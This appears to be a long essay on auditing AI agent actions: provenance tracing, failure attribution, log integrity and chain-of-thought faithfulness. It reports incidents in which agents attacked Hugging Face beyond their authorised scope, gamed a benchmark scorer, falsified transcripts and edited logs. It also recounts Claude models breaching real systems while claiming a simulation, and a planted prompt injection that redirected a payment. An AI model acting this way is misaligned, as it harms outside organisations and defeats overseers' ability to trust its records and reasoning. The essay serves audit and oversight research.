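| wasAttributedTo | an entity to a responsible agent | the comment to its author |
| actedOnBehalfOf | an agent to the one it served | the coding agent to the user |

The relations point from effects back to sources, so a reviewer can start at the deletion and work backwards. Tool call 31 removed the file. Its command came from the model's latest response, which the model wrote using its whole context, meaning all the text it had at that moment, including the user's request and result 30. Result 30 came from tool call 30, which read the file containing the comment. The log doesn't record where the comment came from, but the project's version history may show who wrote it and when, which could be two years earlier.

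King and Chen automated this kind of search for break-ins in *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003). Their tool, BackTracker, helps an administrator who finds a strange program on a server work out how it got there. It uses a log of which process started which, and which process read or wrote which file. Starting from the strange program, it works backward through the log and adds anything that could have influenced what it has already found. It leaves out events that came too late to matter, such as a change to a file after the program had read it. The result might be a chain from the program to a command shell, then to the web server, and finally to a connection from outside.

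The method can show only what could have influenced an action. A process may read a file and ignore its contents, and the log would look the same if it had used them.

### The dependency explosion

This matters little for a program that reads one file, writes another and exits. But a mail program may run for a week, read a thousand messages and then save one attachment. As far as the log shows, the attachment could depend on any of those messages. Security researchers call this the dependency explosion. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) reduced it by splitting a program's run into units, roughly one for each request it handles, and linking each output only to the inputs of its own unit.

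A language model has the same problem, and splitting the session doesn't solve it. The model normally rereads the whole transcript so far before every tool call. By tool call 31, it had the user's request and thirty results in its context. A provenance graph would link the deletion to the comment, but also, in the same way, to an unrelated file the agent had opened at the start. Nian and colleagues point out that agent logs in general record what each step did but not what it relied on, so someone has to infer the dependencies.

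*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents by adding classes for the agent, its tools, each model call, and the prompt and response. Souza and colleagues applied it to a metal 3D printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model explores options for the next one, and an agent uses a language model to help choose between them. An error can spread from one layer to the next, so it helps to trace a flaw back to a particular prompt and the sensor data in it. Souza and colleagues also want the provenance graph to show which input data led an agent to a decision. The graph can list what was in the prompt, but it can't show which line influenced the decision because their model treats the whole prompt as a single entity.

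*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a finer graph that links each argument of a tool call to the user's prompt or the earlier tool calls that supplied it, and treats a value with no known source as if an attacker had provided it. In the test-suite session, this would link the file name in `rm test_old_export.py` to an earlier result, probably a test run that listed the file as failing. But it wouldn't explain why the agent chose `rm`, the important part of the command, because the agent didn't copy that from anything it had read.

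*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* applies database researchers' terms for this difference to agents. Where-provenance is the place a value came from, why-provenance is the set of records that justify an output, and how-provenance is the way the system built the output from them. A database can supply all three because it follows an explicit query. Reviewers have no such query to inspect for a model, so they can often easily trace where the values in a tool call came from, but they mostly have to guess which records justified the call.

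Tools for recording all this are still incomplete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems often record sources or tool calls, but that none of the benchmarks it lists tests the complete chain.

### One question about one action

Part of the difficulty is that "what caused this action?" can mean several things. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, published in September 2026, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues proposed having the reviewer specify which meaning they want. Their system takes the session history, one action and a plain-English question about that action. It returns a source, which is the point where the relevant basis for the action first took effect, and the later steps that carried it forward.

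In one example, a customer books a flight by mistake and gives the agent the confirmation number 3RK2T9. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes a booking. The agent asks, the customer says yes, and the agent cancels the flight. If the question is which policy governed the cancellation, the source is the clause requiring a yes, and the intermediate steps are the agent's request and the customer's answer. The customer's earlier message is the source if the question is where the confirmation number came from.

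The benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 such questions. Most come from simulated customer-service sessions in τ²-bench, and the rest from AgentDojo, where planted text is meant to hijack the agent. The questions cover the policy behind an action, where a value came from, the effects of an earlier failure, and the events leading to an unsafe action. GPT-5.6 drafted the answers and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 cases they both audited, but across the whole benchmark at least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the sources. In each of these cases another source was also plausible, and the reviewers chose one after discussion.

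The method assumes that a customer can't inspect the model behind the agent, so it uses small open models in its place. A small model reads the history and faces a choice between the recorded action and an alternative that lacks whatever the question is about. For a question about the reservation number, the alternative is to act without committing to that number. J is the margin by which the model's output favours the recorded action, averaged over both orders of the two options. The system then calculates how sensitive J is to each token in the history:

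aᵢ = ‖∂J/∂eᵢ‖₁

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i inside the model. The system multiplies aᵢ by exp(Rᵢ/τ), where Rᵢ is the token's similarity to the question and τ controls how much that similarity counts. It adds up the resulting scores within each message and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long messages don't rank higher just because they are long. Three small models each rank the messages this way. If they agree on the top message, the system takes it as the source. Otherwise a fourth model chooses from their top three candidates.

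On 1,041 questions kept aside for testing, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time. The best of the larger models that Liu and colleagues simply asked, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, and newer models might well do better. The averages also hide large differences between the types of question:

| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
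| --- | --- | --- |
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The two performed almost equally well on the intermediate steps. The system took 7.4 seconds per question, compared with 10.5 for the fastest of the large commercial models and 14.1 for Sonnet, though the hardware differed. The system also has no per-question fee.

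The system did worst at identifying where a value came from, which should be the easiest question. When it got the origin wrong, it usually picked a later message that repeated the value. In one session, an agent found the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's old order and used it twice. The system named the first use as the source, but a plain text search would have found the order. For exact values like this, a reviewer should probably try a text search first.

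Liu and colleagues say they trace the visible basis of an action, not its causes inside the model. One of their results supports this distinction. On sessions produced by the open model Qwen3.5-9B, some smaller models identified the annotated sources more accurately than Qwen3.5-9B did, even though they were worse at reproducing its actions. If the method detected what caused Qwen3.5-9B's actions, that model should have had an advantage. The scores seem to reflect how well a model can follow the logic of the transcript.

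The system also always returns a source. If a reviewer used the system to find which instruction permitted the deletion in the test-suite session, it would return something, perhaps the comment or the user's request, even if no instruction permitted the deletion.

### A reservation number and a wish to cancel

Provenance can establish that the number 3RK2T9 came from the customer's message, but that would also be true if the customer had written "What's the baggage allowance on 3RK2T9?" or "Don't cancel 3RK2T9." To find out whether the customer wanted the cancellation, a reviewer has to read what the customer said about the number. The customer's later yes is strong evidence that they did, but they were agreeing to a cancellation with a full refund. If the airline then refused the refund, the customer could fairly say that they had never agreed to cancel without one.

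Provenance is more useful for ruling things out. In one AgentDojo session, a user asked an agent to read a file and update their account with the new address it contained. The file also contained a planted instruction to send money to a certain account, and the agent obeyed. The account number traces to the file and not to anything the user wrote, which is good evidence that the user didn't intend the payment. But the new address came from the same file, and the user did want the agent to use it. So a reviewer can't distrust every value from a file, and still has to work out what the user wanted from it.

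If a value appears nowhere in the context, the agent may have invented it. But the agent may also have calculated the value or remembered it from training, so the reviewer should check those possibilities before calling it a fabrication.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Related research looks in failed sessions for the decisive error, usually defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the session succeed. The Who&When benchmark, which started much of this work in 2025, contains 184 failed sessions in which people marked the decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original accuracies on its two parts as 25.5% and 8.8%.

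*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7% on the same benchmark, ahead of the seven other methods tested, and came within three steps in 71.7% of sessions. In its method, a language model builds a graph of which steps used the results of which others, marks the suspicious steps, and traces how each error spread. In one session, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, and a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the table with another list at step 16, so the answer at step 19 was five shared films instead of six. Because the table was correct, the system identified step 16 as the error, as the human annotators had. In the last stage, a model judges whether a correction would have saved the session, but the method does not rerun the session to check.

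Scores are much higher when researchers plant the error. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful session exactly up to some point and then injects a mistake, which gives 12,326 failed sessions with a known error. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.9% on the text sessions with a simple statistical model trained on word and character patterns.

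The model's accuracy fell to 27.1% on naturally occurring failures from another benchmark, which was still better than the other methods tested. On the planted errors, it kept 86.8% accuracy even when the content words were hidden. This suggests it had partly learned what planted errors look like, which would be little help to someone reviewing a real session.

Even the labels marking which step caused a failure are doubtful. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that failed without any visible error. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the session, matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time, because most of these agents had stopped too early. The rule does badly on some other benchmarks, so it doesn't account for all the results. But when they replayed 596 failures to look for a step after which the goal was out of reach, they found one in only 66. In the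 other sessions, the agent could still have finished the task when it stopped.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the step where a session first went wrong may differ from the step whose correction would have saved it. The test-suite session may have first gone wrong when the agent accepted the comment without question, but a closing message that mentioned the deletion could still have saved the release.

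The best evidence on what such labels measure comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed sessions in which an agent was fixing bugs, restored the files as they stood at many points in each session, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of successful runs estimates V(hₜ), the chance of success given the history h up to step t. The loss at a step is:

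Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

In a failed session, the drops in the agent's chance of success from step to step add up to the chance it had at the start. Nearly all of the loss can come from one step, or it can be spread over many steps.

Four AI judges, including GPT-6 Astra, read the same sessions and named the first mistake. At 66% of the steps they named, the chance of success didn't fall. Only 7 of their 188 answers picked the step where it fell the most. A human annotator did only slightly better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested. Two of the judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 sessions that had succeeded.

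The judges tended to notice a wrong idea when the agent wrote it into the code, but the damage usually came earlier, while the agent was still reading. In one session, a search at step 6 that most people would overlook led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32.

In 30 of the 47 sessions, no single step accounted for at least half of the loss, so the facts don't support naming one decisive step in them. Shen and colleagues' method needs hundreds of reruns per session, and in simulations based on their measurements it still picked the exact step only 28% of the time. They studied two related open models on one kind of task, so the figures may not apply to other agents.

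This approach also depends on the right measure of success. If the measure in the test-suite session were a passing test run, the deletion would raise the chance of success to nearly 1 and look like the agent's best move. The reviewer would have to measure something the user cared about, such as whether the export feature still worked.

### A test of what logs reveal about causes

Liu and colleagues compare their system with people's reading of the transcript. Shen and colleagues measure real effects, but on the success of a whole session rather than on the choice of a single action. A study that combined the two approaches could show how well a log shows what caused an action.

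The researchers would need sessions they can restore and rerun, from a model that is still available. The Qwen3.5-9B sessions in A³Bench would be a reasonable place to start, because the model is open. For each action, the researchers would change one item in the context at a time, such as the comment in the test file, and resample to measure how much less often the agent took the action. They would also have to change some items in pairs, in case either item was enough on its own to cause the action. Reviewers and attribution systems that had seen only the log would then predict which changes mattered most.

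The study should compare these predictions with those of a simple rule, such as always naming the most recent message. If people or systems did much better than the rule and usually picked the item with the largest effect, a log would be decent evidence of causes, at least for the kinds of action tested. If they agreed with one another but not with the reruns, as the judges of failed sessions sometimes did, their explanations would show what could justify an action but not what produced it. The study should include plenty of actions like `rm`, where the agent made a choice, because a text search can already trace most copied values.

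## Whether the record is complete and true

A reviewer who reads the log of the test-suite session has to assume that it is complete and unaltered. In the summer of 2026, investigators had to test that assumption on the records of about 1,200 agents, many of which were inclined to tamper with them.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

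### The investigation at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account of the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

They worked from a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and they left most of the reading to AI analysts. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask OpenAI for more data but couldn't retrieve it themselves.

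The investigators had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't ask the model follow-up questions or rerun it, which makes the investigation a good test of what reviewers can learn from records alone when those records include the reasoning.

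### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Hugging Face concluded from its own evidence that the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the test solutions, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark scored them.

The agents' messages and reasoning show why. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw, so they went looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Their motive would have been very hard to guess from the actions alone,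 since it rested on a belief in a check that didn't exist.

The figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, on the morning of 11 July. An AI analyst labelled every reason it found in each agent's transcript:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
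| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or transcripts. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels closely. They also found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's transcript for reasons other than copying its solution.

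So Hugging Face was probably wrong about the agents' main motive, but not about what they were looking for. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, and an agent with either motive would have opened them.

The records are much clearer on whether the agents knew they were exceeding their task. The instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, and very few held back because of it.

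### Checking the transcripts against the message board

The investigators had to find out how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The message board separately recorded some of the same events, so they could use it for a check that auditors would call tracing. If an agent had posted a message, its transcript should contain the tool call that posted it.

Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. They found the exact tool call for 93. For six more they could identify the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or had lost a section when the agent's working environment was reset. They couldn't trace the remaining message to any agent. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained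 only a bit over 90% of it. This is consistent with a separate estimate that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the activity.

A sample of 100 is fairly small, and with 93 matches, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. The check also covers only activity that involved the board. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both sets of records, and no sample of messages would reveal it. Some agents exchanged files elsewhere, though the investigators' scans suggest this was a small minority of the communication.

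Time was another gap. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and a reviewer needs the order of events to know which message could have influenced which action. Agents sometimes saw the real time during their work, for instance when they ran a command that prints the date. Wijk and colleagues used these moments as fixed points and spread the entries between them evenly:

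t_k = t_a + (t_b − t_a) × (k − a) / (b − a)

Here a and b are the positions of two entries with known times, and k is the position of an entry between them. If entry 100 happened at 12:00 and entry 140 at 12:20, the formula puts entry 110 at 12:05.

The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The tests somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, which makes the hidden ones easy to estimate. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, ten with known times and ten with estimated times. The known times were accurate to within a few seconds and the estimated ones to within a few minutes. This is accurate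 enough to order the stages of a five-day incident, but often not to tell which of two agents acted first within the same few minutes.

### What the first selection left out

Before the investigators had 1,300 transcripts, OpenAI gave them about 80 on their first visit and about 200 more later. OpenAI had picked these roughly 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the weaknesses the agents had used.

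On the second visit, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 15 sampled messages about the attack to this smaller set, but could trace only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then traced 25% of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. After allowing for matches the search had missed, it estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

Before that visit, the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to proceed with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI accepted because assembling the full records would have taken much longer. After the tracing results, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simpler rule that selected agents that had used the main message board during the incident. Some were already in the first set.

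The broader set changed the account considerably. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was an agent's name, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as the investigators had thought. A successor with nearly the same name had sent other agents hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The investigators had also been unsure whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent, and how sophisticated the coordination was. Once they could trace almost any message to its author, they could follow a project from one agent to the next. They also learned that some of the transcripts contained false entries.

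Each of the first 285 transcripts was probably sound. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted any of the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But a reviewer who verified every entry could still have misunderstood the incident, because OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search finds agents that broke in but can easily miss those that spent days on the cheating projects from which the attack grew.

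The same can happen on a small scale. If the programmer in the test-suite case sent a reviewer only the tool calls that mention the deleted file, the calls would all be genuine, but the reviewer wouldn't see whether the agent had first made ten calls trying to repair the test.

### False entries and hash chains

In small tests, agents had falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they did this to fool the scorer, not human investigators, and the false entries were easy to spot.

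Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that they missed subtler falsifications. They consider it unlikely, because an agent that could falsify its transcript without leaving a trace would probably have made cruder attempts first, and they found nothing beyond small tests. This argument is reasonable as long as agents have to learn by trial and error in recorded sessions, but it would be weaker for an agent that already knew how to falsify its transcript.

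Engineers usually protect logs with a hash chain, which is what the two linking fields in Sharif's proposed format are for. The system computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and the chain begins with an agreed starting value h_0. Suppose the log of the test-suite session has 38 entries, one for each tool call and its result, and someone later edits entry 31 to show the agent reading the test file instead of deleting it. The edited entry no longer matches h_31. If the editor recomputes h_31, then h_32 no longer matches, because it depends on h_31, and so on to the end of the log.

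Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every hash after it, so someone else has to keep a copy of the last hash. The copy also makes it possible to detect whether anyone has removed entries from the end, since the shortened chain would still be valid by itself.

A hash chain can reveal changes made to an entry after it was written, but not whether the entry was true to begin with. If the system logs a false result, the chain preserves it just as it would a true one. If the system never records an action, the entries before and after the missing one link together normally, and the chain looks complete.

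In the OpenAI case, agents could have edited or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, since the agents had little reason to do it and every attempt the investigators saw had failed. The investigators could have checked if the package store had kept a hash-chained log, with the hashes stored elsewhere. But the chain wouldn't have exposed the falsified tool calls or recovered the activity lost in resets.

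### Records the agent can't reach

The agents could also find logs of their actions inside their working environments, and they commonly edited them. The edits did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a separate mechanism. If OpenAI had relied on the logs inside those environments, the investigators would have been reading records that the agents could rewrite.

In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A first step is to store the log out of the agent's reach, but this protects entries only after they arrive. An agent that controls the machine sending the entries can falsify them before they are stored.

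To catch a false report, a reviewer needs a record from whoever the action affected. In the July incident, that was Hugging Face. In the test-suite case, it could be the service that hosts the project's code. Once the agent's changes reached the service, its copy would lack the third test, whatever the agent's log contained.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. It was published on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected the attack with OpenAI. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, enough to rebuild a timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched. But it didn't know which model was responsible, or whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody could download.

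OpenAI, by contrast, held the transcripts but didn't know what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline based on about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had taken over as a base for the attack, and matched them with its own platform logs.

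| | Hugging Face | Investigators at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main evidence | About 17,600 actions, from its own logs and those on the outside server | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Attacker | "The agent" | About 700 agents, nearly all based on two OpenAI models |
| Main motive | Stealing test solutions | Understanding the scorer |
| What the agents reached | Five datasets and some operational records | Several private database records and private repositories |

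Hugging Face's records are better evidence of damage than the transcripts, which are better evidence of who acted and why. The two sources differ markedly on the number of attackers. Hundreds of agents dividing the work among themselves could look like one very active intruder to Hugging Face.

The two accounts agree on how the attack ended. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding that their credentials no longer worked. This corroboration is modest but valuable, because Hugging Face had no obvious reason to support OpenAI's account.

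However, Hugging Face's record isn't fully independent of the agents. The agents had complete control of the outside server, so the logs recovered from it deserve less trust than Hugging Face's own. Matching the two sets of logs filled in details and also helped check the server logs, since a false entry there would be unlikely to have a counterpart in Hugging Face's logs.

### Objections to the terms of access

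OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. Critics objected that the agents' misconduct began before that period and continued after it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into other companies' systems. After 13 July, they also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

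The questions were also narrow. They didn't cover why the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Some critics thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they realised the agents had learned to coordinate before the period under detailed study. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped an earlier message board.

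Wijk and colleagues answer that they agreed to a limited scope, and their report lists what it left out. They also give OpenAI's reasons for the dates, which are that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. These limits are sensible for a study of the attack but much less suitable for a study of how the agents came to behave this way, since OpenAI researchers told the investigators that models had been improvising message boards since at least May.

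Other critics doubted that the investigation was independent. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, the copy of the board and free use of its models for the analysis. It could remove any non-public information from the report and will decide whether to invite outsiders next time.

The investigators concede that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions. They also state that, apart from the removals they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. But readers can't check the evidence as closely as the investigators could. The private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word, so many of the published examples are paraphrases.

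The terms of access probably harmed the report's coverage more than its findings. The investigators used OpenAI's data to show that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was inadequate, and they said so publicly, which is evidence against OpenAI having controlled the result. However, they could fix the problem only because OpenAI agreed to share more.

Governments can seek records without a company's invitation. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A subpoena can obtain records that a company would prefer to keep private, but only if someone created them.

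### Matching the two sides' records

The most informative check for this incident would be to match Hugging Face's record with the transcripts, action by action. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' timelines, but they relied on the message board to test completeness, and it also came from OpenAI.

An outsider could draw a random sample of the actions that Hugging Face recorded and look for each one in the transcripts, then do the same in the other direction. An action that appears only in Hugging Face's records suggests a gap in OpenAI's data. One that appears only in a transcript may have failed to reach Hugging Face, or the transcript entry may be false.

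The overlap would also give an estimate of how much both records missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by catching some twice. If one record contains n₁ actions, the other n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose Hugging Face's record contains 17,600 actions, the transcripts contain 20,000, and 16,000 actions appear in both (the last two figures are invented). The estimated total is then 22,000. The two records together contain 21,600 different actions, so about 400 would be missing from both. The estimate is too low if the same actions tend to be missing from both records, for example because an agent hid them from everyone.

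Measuring how often reviewers notice that a log is incomplete or false would take an experiment. Researchers could run agents in a test environment, keep a full record on the receiving systems, and then remove or falsify known entries in the agents' logs. Some reviewers would get only the altered log, others would also get a hash chain, and the rest would get both plus the receiving systems' records. The researchers should make some changes before computing the hashes and some afterwards, since a chain can reveal only the later ones. If reviewers with only the log found most of the changes, a company could reasonably rely on its own records. If they found few until they saw the receiving systems' records, nobody should treat a log from one side as proof in a serious dispute.

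## Whether the written reasoning gives the real reasons

A complete and unaltered transcript can still mislead a reviewer, because the reasons an agent writes down may not be why it acted. Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought reflects what drove the model's behaviour. In version A of the reasoning from the test-suite session, the agent says it deleted the test because of the "obsolete" comment. That reasoning is faithful if the comment led the agent to delete the test, but not if the agent would have deleted it without the comment.

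### The hint test

Nobody can look up a model's real reason for an answer, so researchers plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with an added hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model chooses C only when the hint is there, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. A simple score is:

F = m / s

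The score F is m/s, where s is the number of runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer and m is the number of those runs in which its reasoning mentions the hint. If 200 runs switch and 60 of them mention the hint (invented figures), F is 0.3. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so researchers also have to estimate how many runs would have switched without the hint. If they estimate 20, and none of those 20 mention the hint, the score rises to 60/180, or 0.33.

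Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the example questions so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified it with arguments that didn't mention the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models that reason at length before answering. Their written reasoning also often left out hints they had used.

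*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue about preferences reaches the model. The cue in the test-suite session was a comment in a file, so results for hints in a user's own message may not apply to it.

The hint test also treats a mention as a sign of honesty. METR's maths experiments showed that reasoning can reveal an influence without mentioning it. A model can also mention an awkward fact and then argue it away, which the test would count as faithful. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a related difference between models that departed from source documents they were supposed to follow. GPT-4o's reasoning usually didn't mention the departure. A Claude Sonnet model more often wrote a responsible-looking safety assessment instead of doing the task. A reader who hadn't seen the original instruction would probably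 accept that assessment.

### Anthropic's first account

The most instructive cases of 2026 involve reasons that sound respectable. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had gained access to three real organisations' systems. Each model had to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Each was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

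Anthropic attributed the attacks to Claude having been told that it was offline, which led it to take the real systems it found for parts of the exercise. Anthropic called this belief arguably reasonable and judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest model, an internal research model, had stopped by itself, while the oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, had continued after recognising that its target was real. But it cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

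The July report already contained a reason to doubt that Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning gave its real reasons. Claude had planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities that issued the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and because the system date was in 2026. Anthropic still reported as a fact that Claude believed the registry was simulated.

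On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that claim because it had rested only on what Claude said it believed. The paper explained that Anthropic had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. Anthropic had since found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first scan had missed, but the known facts about the first three had hardly changed. Anthropic now attributed them to the models' biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify an action, and their recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

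### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

Mythos 5 had read in the fictional company's files that an employee regularly installed a package, which didn't yet exist on PyPI. If Mythos 5 registered the package's name, its own code would reach the target. It spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, which required an email address. It tried to get money for a phone number so that it could register an email address, and eventually found a free email provider that worked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

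Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the session by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the session, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of actions. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

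This gap probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies hadn't seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access, and Anthropic had asked them the question directly. A person given the same prompt might also assume the first convincing web page was staged.

That excuse gets weaker as the evidence builds up, though. Suppose Mythos 5 started with a 1% chance that the internet was real, and each new sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation (both figures are invented). Ten independent signs would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰:

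1/99 × 1,024 ≈ 10.3

That is a probability of about 91%. The signs weren't really independent, since a very good replica would produce all of them, so a fair-minded agent's confidence should still have risen, but more slowly than this.

Mythos 5 became more certain that it was in a simulation. Shortly after it committed to the upload, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged real-world effects when investigators paused the transcript and asked about them. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package. It rose again to about 40% after the system replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary for the second time. This suggests that the model's own accumulated text was helping to sustain its claim that it was in a simulation.

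The reruns are the best evidence that the claim wasn't the reason for the model's actions. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it wrote that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

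A model that had attacked only because it thought nothing was real should have attacked less often once it had doubts. A milder explanation is that "might be real" still leaves a simulation more likely. Another condition partly supports this. When the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the simulation claim did matter, because the model stopped when it could no longer defend the claim, though it needed very little evidence to defend it.

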